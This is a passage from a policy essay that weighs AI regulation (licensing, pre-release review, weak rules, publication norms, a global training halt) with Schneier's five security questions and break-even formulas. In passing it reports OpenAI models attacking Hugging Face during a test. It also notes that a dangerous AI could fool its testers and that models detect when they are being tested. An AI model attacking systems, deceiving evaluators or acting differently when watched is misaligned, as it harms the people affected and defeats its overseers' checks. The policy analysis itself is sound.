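2. A regulator who insists on such a guarantee must therefore keep people away from the model itself and let them use only a restricted service, such as a chatbot.
3. People with the full model have far more power than people with the service. They can retrain it, study its workings and use it to build better models, so their lead grows.
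4. If AI becomes extremely powerful, everyone who wants money or power will try to get a full model. Rich companies and governments can train their own, and others can use theft, bribery or blackmail, since a model is only a file of numbers.
5. Licensing makes it harder for new developers to compete, and it gives a licensing board the final say over who may build the technology. Established companies have every reason to try to capture that board.
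6. The most powerful technology then belongs to a few companies, governments and criminals, while everyone else lacks the means to defend themselves. Howard thinks that differences in power this large have historically led to violence and subservience.

Howard accepts that licensing will do only modest harm if AI stops improving. He cleverly aims his warning at the possibility that AI becomes immensely powerful, which is the main reason supporters want licenses.

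Howard argues that models will leak to the rich and the ruthless but not to the public, so power will still be concentrated. That is coherent, but it depends on how easy theft is. If security is good, fewer criminals get the models, and the danger comes mainly from the license holders. If security is very bad, the models may spread so widely that nobody keeps much of an advantage.

The second premise is weaker. Few safety rules require a guarantee, and a regulator could license a model after deciding that the remaining risk was acceptable. Howard is right that an open model can never offer the same assurance as a restricted service, because its users can retrain it. A strict licensing system would therefore probably end open releases of the most powerful models, at least in the countries that adopted it. That would be a much greater loss now than in 2023, when Howard considered the best open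 models no better than second-tier commercial ones. On one test of AI coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent, compared with 66.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

Moonshot would also make licensing less effective, because it is a well-funded foreign company that an American license would not bind. Howard expected a different way around limits on training, in which volunteers might pool their gaming computers and governments would have to monitor personal computers to stop them.

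Howard would rather regulate how people use AI, hold the people who misuse it liable and protect sensitive equipment, such as machines that print DNA. He reasons that a model can't do harm until someone uses it, so developing one can't be harmful. But the OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face during a test, when one of them had not yet been released. Howard could reply that a test is a use, but then rules about use would have to apply inside the developer's laboratory, and they would begin to resemble the rules he opposes.

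### Government review before release

The announcement of Mythos revived the idea of government approval. By May 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering an executive order that might require a formal review of new models before release. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Lyons (2026) objects to comparing such a review to drug approval. A drug has fixed chemical properties and risks that testers can measure, whereas a language model can receive a nearly infinite range of inputs, and even its developers can't predict all its failures. Lyons argues that a certificate of safety would therefore offer "at most a false sense of security".

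False assurance is a security risk if it makes people less careful. A hospital might connect an approved model to its records with fewer checks of its own, much as lenders might stop checking applicants who show a trusted identity card. But Lyons goes too far with "at most", because he concedes in the same sentence that certification can reduce some risks. His main example is hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, which is hard to rule out. Testing whether a model can write a working attack on the Linux kernel is much easier, as Moonshot showed. A regulator could report the results of such tests without declaring the model safe.

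Lyons also says that review favors large firms. Anthropic and OpenAI can afford compliance more easily than a startup can, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for federal licensing in 2023. Lyons is mainly concerned about lost competition and innovation, which belong under Schneier's fifth question, on costs and trade-offs. Favoring large firms creates a security risk only if something like Howard's further claim holds, that a market with few developers has a single point of failure and that its leaders have a larger profit motive for taking risks.

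He would rely on companies' concern for their reputations, as in the restricted release of Mythos, and on lawsuits after harm occurs. An industry can learn a lot about ordinary injuries from lawsuits, but they are a poor way to deal with a disaster that leaves nobody able to sue.

### How weak rules can help

Some rules are lighter than licensing and require developers to publish safety plans, report incidents or protect whistleblowers. Michael Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, supports these rules, although he also wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe. He thinks weak rules would prevent few catastrophes directly. Mandatory testing, for instance, has only a small chance of catching an extinction-level danger, because an AI capable of killing everyone could also fool its testers.

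Dickens expects more from the indirect effects. A government that later wants to stop dangerous training must know who can do it, so monitoring developers or hardware now would make a ban easier to enforce. Published tests and protected whistleblowers would make the public more likely to hear about an alarming failure while there is time to act. Weak laws might also get politicians used to regulating AI, though he looked for evidence of this and found it inconclusive. The most rigorous work he found was a 1983 review of research on whether people who agree to a small request become more willing to agree to a large one. The results were mixed, with some suggesting that people became less willing.

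This is a fairly good answer to Howard and Lyons, though Dickens discusses neither of them. A whistleblower law doesn't give a board control over who may build AI, and an incident report doesn't certify that anything is safe. These rules avoid most of the new risks of licensing because they collect information and leave the decisions for later, but they are useful only if somebody acts on that information.

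Dickens acknowledges that campaigning for weak rules takes time away from campaigning for strong ones, and that the rules can slow technological progress and delay its benefits. Both are trade-offs. He also worries about regulation fatigue, in which politicians decide that the existing rules are enough. That is a security risk if it prevents a stronger law. It is the same danger as Lyons's false certificate, except that legislators are the ones who relax. Weak rules might also get in the way of better voluntary ones, but Dickens doubts that companies would adopt them.

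Some individual rules could also backfire. A law that makes companies follow their published safety plans may encourage them to publish plans that commit them to nothing. Tests give companies a target to train toward, and models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Dickens calls export controls on AI chips the closest thing to a free win, but a reader commented that they harm international cooperation. If so, the controls could make a worldwide ban harder to achieve.

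### Weighing attackers against defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe worked out a way to compare a measure's security gains with its losses while studying whether AI researchers should publish work that others could misuse. The debate had started in 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text. Critics borrowed an argument from computer security, where researchers usually publish the flaws they find after giving the software's maker time to fix them.

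If the security measure is withholding research, Schneier's third question is how much useful knowledge this keeps from attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe consider whether attackers would make the discovery themselves or learn it from one another, and whether they could use it. Publication helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to apply the research but could not have done it themselves. Withholding therefore does little against a government with excellent scientists, or against a criminal who couldn't understand the paper.

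The fourth question is then how much withholding takes away from defenders. They lose little if they already knew of the danger, or if no good defense exists. The case for publishing is stronger for software flaws, because a programmer can often write a patch in weeks and send it to everyone over the internet. Other weaknesses are much harder to repair. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. AI often exploits social habits that are harder still to change. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone, and people can't easily stop recognizing one another by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases.

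They reject the popular excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and want researchers to choose the policy they would like the whole field to follow. This is a useful correction to analyses of marginal risk that look at one release at a time. It is also awkward for Moonshot, because DeepSeek's higher score would no longer excuse the release of K3.1 Pro. Moonshot would have to defend a general rule that open models may follow a few months behind closed ones, however capable the closed ones become. It makes part of that case by arguing that capability should spread gradually and that defenders benefit from access.

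The framework covers deliberate misuse, with an appendix suggesting how to extend it to accidents. It supplies no numbers, so two people could still disagree about how many attackers a publication would help. It also doesn't cover Schneier's fifth question, whether the security is worth what people give up for it. Shevlane and Dafoe explicitly set aside the other benefits of publishing, including economic growth, scientific progress and greater civilian involvement in science, though they accept that these might outweigh a loss of security. Someone using the framework could therefore find that the K3.1 Pro weights help attackers more than defenders and still not know whether Moonshot should have released them, because the framework doesn't count help with coding, which is what most people who download a coding model want.

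## The fifth question: costs, and whether a halt on AI training is worth them

Schneier's fifth question, about costs and trade-offs, is hardest to answer for a measure with large promised benefits and heavy demands, such as a worldwide halt on training more capable AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, set out a treaty of this kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which they presented at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI.

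### The halt agreement under the first four questions

The treaty is meant to keep humanity alive and in control of its future. The threat is superintelligence, the smarter-than-human AI that Yudkowsky and Soares warn might kill everyone, deliberately or as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 percent. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, assuming AI comes to outperform people at all tasks.

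The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, with these main rules:

- Training: The treaty measures a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model from January 2025, took about four times the legal maximum.
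- Chips: Governments would find existing AI chips and track new ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored facility.
- Research: Governments would ban work that leads toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, so officials could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.
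- Enforcement: Violators would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and after that unspecified measures to disrupt their work.

People could keep using existing AI, and there would be exemptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

Scher and colleagues believe these rules would have been technically sufficient when they wrote them, in late 2025, but are unsure how long the treaty would last. They worry about secret state projects, countries that refuse to join, and new methods that need less computing power. They want the halt to start before anyone trains a dangerous model, because governments would otherwise also have to control how people use it. Controlling use is a bigger problem now that anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

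Scher and colleagues also admit that the political will does not exist. A June 2026 Financial Times column, which The Irish Times ran as *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), called for an AI disarmament treaty between the United States and China, and suggested that public fear might make room for regulation. That is some encouragement, but a column is far from a negotiation. A treaty that only some countries keep is worse than one that nobody signs, because its members bear the costs of a halt while others catch up. If the United States stopped alone, Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

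The treaty would also create new risks. Inspectors could leak secrets, and a covert project could overtake everyone who complied. The unspecified enforcement measures could include sabotage or an air strike, either of which might start a war. The most serious objection to the halt is that governments could abuse their control over chips and researchers.

### Who bears the costs

| Cost | Who bears it |
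|---|---|
| More capable general AI arrives years or decades later | Everyone who would have used it, including patients waiting for treatments it might have found |
| Lost investment and sales | AI developers, chipmakers and their shareholders |
| Loss of the lead in AI | The United States |
| Closed fields of research and interviews with officials | AI researchers |
| Registration and inspection | Owners of large groups of AI chips |
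| Inspectors and intelligence work | Taxpayers in member states |
| Export controls and possible sanctions | Countries outside the treaty |

The delay is probably by far the largest cost, and it is easy to overlook because it is not a direct expense. In *Rules for Robots*, a 2023 paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, Broughel gives the example of golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, regulation delayed it by as much as ten years. The rules were European, but the people who went without the rice lived mostly in poor countries.

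The halt could spread its costs in a similar way. Only the United States and China would sit on the treaty's executive council at first, but people everywhere would wait longer for the benefits of AI. They would also be safer if the treaty worked, so the halt would not simply burden the weak to benefit the strong.

### Break-even analysis

Schneier's list has no formula for combining the answers. John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, who studies the reliability of infrastructure, applied such a formula to American spending on counterterrorism. Schneier featured their work on his blog in *Counterterrorism Security Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2011).

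Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, calculate a measure's benefit by multiplying three numbers: the chance of a successful attack without the measure, the losses from that attack, and the share of the risk that the measure removes. They then compare the benefit with the cost. Multiplying matters even when the numbers are rough. The Department of Homeland Security had sometimes added scores instead, giving a target up to 20 points for the likelihood of an attack and up to 80 for vulnerability and consequences, so a target that nobody would ever attack could still qualify for protection.

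The likelihood is usually the hardest number to find, so Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, start from the cost and work backward. Annual spending on domestic counterterrorism rose by about $75 billion after September 11. They assume, generously, that the extra money halved the risk. An attack like the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing does about $500 million of damage, so the spending breaks even only if terrorists would otherwise have carried out 300 such attacks every year. In the twelve years after September 11, only 54 cases of Islamist terrorism came to light in the United States, and those terrorists killed 19 people. Mueller and Stewart conclude that the increase was probably too large.

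The same method gives a more favorable result for the FBI, whose $3 billion counterterrorism budget would pay for itself if it prevented one attack the size of September 11 every 60 years. Some people will find that rate plausible and others won't, and Mueller and Stewart say their approach "does not of itself make the decision".

Their formula has no separate term for new risks, which Schneier covers in his fourth question. They do cite an estimate that airport delays push enough travelers onto the roads to kill 500 more people a year, but they treat this as a cost and leave it out of the $75 billion. With a term for new risks, the rule is to adopt a measure if

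p × L × r − N > C

Here p is the chance of the harm without the measure, L is the loss if it happens, r is the share of the risk that the measure removes, N is the expected loss from new risks, and C is the cost. All the figures must cover the same period. The following ones are invented, with p at 2 percent and L at $10 trillion:

| | r = 0.3 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss prevented (p × L × r) | $60 billion | $40 billion |
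| Expected loss from new risks (N) | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Cost (C) | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Result | +$10 billion | −$10 billion |

The measure breaks even when it removes a quarter of the risk. Two analysts who agree about everything else will disagree about whether it is worth the costs if one expects it to remove 20 percent of the risk and the other expects 30 percent. Few people could estimate the effect of an AI policy that precisely.

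### When the loss is extinction

The comparison of costs and benefits changes when the possible loss is human extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates the highest extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for AI that raised economic growth to 30 percent a year. In its main scenario, the limit is a one-off risk of 0.28 percent. The paper attributes an estimate of roughly 1 percent to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who is among the least worried experts. Even at that level of risk, the planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid it.

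By that standard even a very expensive halt looks cheap, but the paper's calculation assumes that the money makes a good outcome certain. A halt might fail, and it might cause a catastrophe of its own. Suppose that q is the chance that the halt causes a disaster as bad as extinction, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny. N is then q × L, if the halt creates no other new risks, and the rule becomes

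(p × r − q) × L > C

When L is enormous, C hardly matters unless p × r and q are almost equal. The halt is then worth adopting if the new risk of this kind that it creates, q, is smaller than the risk it removes, p × r. If the danger is 10 percent and the halt would remove half of it, the halt does more good than harm as long as it adds less than five percentage points of new risk. If the danger is 1 percent, the limit is half a point. Broughel calls this kind of comparison risk-risk analysis.

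The assumption that a halt would remove half of the danger is also invented, and the true share may be smaller. A halt only postpones superintelligence, so it removes risk for good only if people use the time to learn how to build such a system safely, or decide never to build it.

Losing some of AI's benefits also counts as a risk of a halt. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that powerful AI in the right hands might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. If a halt meant that nobody could prevent one, it would add to the danger.

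### Whether enforcement could cause the catastrophe

Supporters of slowing AI often present the choice as a large risk of extinction against a delay that hardly matters in the long run. This is wrong, according to thedavidsj, in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, because it ignores how governments would enforce the delay. The argument goes as follows:

1. Controlling the world's computing power would require severe measures, and AI is so important that whoever ran them would have great power.
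2. Democracy is already weakening in many places, so political leaders would be more likely to abuse that power to keep themselves in office permanently.
3. A permanent tyranny could involve so much suffering that it would be worse than extinction.

Uranium is a weak precedent for chip controls, though their defenders often cite it. It has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, and a government can control the fuel without monitoring people who use the electricity. AI chips have many legitimate uses. The writer, who played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a way to detect only the dangerous uses without invading everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

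The best reply is Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, in which Scott Alexander defends Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project. Plan A would require chip factories, their customers and data centers to register with the government and submit to inspections. Alexander compares this to the American rules for controlled drugs such as Xanax. Those rules annoy doctors and patients, but they haven't produced a police state, and a month's supply of Xanax costs $14. He thinks chips would be easier to regulate than drugs because there are fewer factories, owned by bigger companies. In January 2026 the Trump administration introduced chip rules that included checks on customers' identities, and Alexander noticed no protest from the people who call Plan A a threat to freedom.

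He does count some costs, including a ban on training new open-weight models after 2030 and possible limits on consumer hardware if it becomes powerful enough. Readers of Astral Codex Ten objected that the hardware limits could expand, because chipmakers would design products just below the legal threshold, developers would learn to train AI on them, and regulators would have to extend the rules to more ordinary computers.

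Alexander's comparison is convincing for chip registration but less useful for the MIRI treaty, which is much stricter than Plan A. Drug regulators let chemists look for a better sedative, and Plan A lets AI become more capable gradually, but the treaty stops that progress and bans some research, perhaps for decades.

Scher and colleagues argue instead that without a halt, a private company will probably build superintelligence, and if the company can control it, between one and ten people might hold unrivaled power. Any tyranny the halt prevents should therefore count in its favor. This is a good argument, because q should measure only the risk that the halt adds. The argument is weakest for the end of the halt, when the governments that control the chips would be in the best position to build superintelligence for themselves. Scher and colleagues suggest a globally monitored project for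 that stage, which would help if the monitors remained independent.

The halt passes the test if the risk of extinction is about 10 percent and a well-kept treaty would remove half of it. If tyranny is as bad as extinction, the treaty would have to add five percentage points of tyranny risk to cancel that benefit, which is a lot for an agreement between rival governments that inspect each other. If the risk of extinction is 1 percent, the case is much weaker, because the limit drops to half a point, and decades of control over chips and research could plausibly add that much. Both limits fall by half if tyranny would be twice as bad as extinction. *Draconian measures* says the new risks are probably much greater than the old ones but does not estimate either.

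### Objections to the method

This verdict depends on probabilities that nobody can measure, so a critic could fairly call the calculation arbitrary. Mueller and Stewart could check their estimates of terrorism risk against the insurance market. In 2009, terrorism coverage for a $303 million property typically cost $9,541 a year, which implies that insurers put the annual chance of an attack on it below one in 30,000. Estimates of extinction risk can't be checked this way, because no insurer sells a policy that nobody would survive to claim.

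Broughel, who otherwise recommends ordinary cost-benefit analysis, thinks it can mislead here. If the possible loss is large enough, the calculation will justify almost any expense to reduce even a tiny chance of it, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. He would instead ask for evidence that the danger is real and that the remedy would work. It is reasonable to ask any policy's supporters for evidence that it would work, but evidence of the danger is harder to provide, since Broughel accepts that society may have only one chance to respond to an existential risk. The calculation still helps show where people disagree. Someone who accepts a 10 percent danger and still opposes the halt must think it would achieve little or add a great deal of risk, and can then argue for that.

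Another objection is that the questions examine one measure at a time, although measures affect one another. An analyst who judged the treaty's training limit and its research ban separately might reject both. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three every year. The treaty's legal maximum for training is a hundred times the level at which monitoring starts, so at that rate developers could match a model trained at the maximum with an unmonitored run in a little over four years. The training limit would therefore not last without the research ban, and the ban would achieve little if companies could use more chips.

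The opposite mistake is to approve a package and get only part of it. Alexander worries that a government might adopt Plan A's ban on open-weight models without its requirement that companies publish their research, which is meant to spread power. The parts of a package can also overlap. Mueller and Stewart mention a study of shopping centers in which reporting suspicious packages cut the risk by 60 percent, while costly bag searches cut it by only 15 percent. It therefore makes sense to evaluate the whole package, then evaluate it again with each major part removed. The five questions can be used this way, but they don't include a step for it.

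The method also tends to favor the status quo, because it examines the new measure but not existing practice. Broughel openly wants a "presumption of liberty". He notes that relying on markets and resilience is the best choice in four of the eight scenarios he considers for advanced AI, while prevention is never clearly best. But in two of those four there is no danger, and in the other two no policy can achieve its aim. The count also doesn't reflect how likely each scenario is.

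Reversing the burden of proof, so that developers would have to prove their technology safe, is no better. Winter and Bullock reject this strict precautionary principle because it ignores the harm that regulation can do. Schneier, whom Mueller and Stewart quote, made a similar complaint that worst-case thinking "can be used to support any position or its opposite". Supporters of a halt can cite extinction as the worst case, and opponents can cite tyranny.

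A fairer approach is to ask the same five questions about the race to build superintelligence. *The Economics of p(doom)* does part of this by calculating when developing the technology would be worth the risk. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) distinguishes cost-benefit analysis from cost-effectiveness analysis, in which regulators would first decide that they must prevent the catastrophe and then look for the cheapest way to do it. They wouldn't have to put a price on extinction, but they could choose a cheap measure with dangerous side effects unless they also compared the risks.

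### Policies that may need no trade-off

Winter and Bullock deny that governments always have to choose between safety and innovation. They propose a strategy they call radical optionality, in which governments prepare to regulate AI without restricting it yet, through reporting requirements, whistleblower protections and better testing of models. One reporting requirement, which the Biden administration proposed but which was later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months. Winter and Bullock think a treaty banning advanced AI is a bad idea and has no realistic chance in the near future.

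They are mostly right that these policies would hardly slow innovation, though they admit that whistleblowers could bring frivolous lawsuits and that audits are more of a burden. But a policy that spares the companies still has costs for somebody else. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on preparation. They argue that a 5 percent chance of improving the arrival of transformative AI would justify the expense, even if the money were wasted the other 95 percent of the time. Broughel warns about this kind of reasoning, and under Schneier's fifth question the taxpayers' money is a trade-off.

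Preparing may still be a good choice, because the preparations would be useful whether or not AI turned out to be dangerous, and they add little risk of tyranny. They also overlap with the early stages of a halt. The staged version of Scher and colleagues' treaty begins with transparency and confidence-building measures, so a government could take some of the same first steps before deciding whether to halt training.
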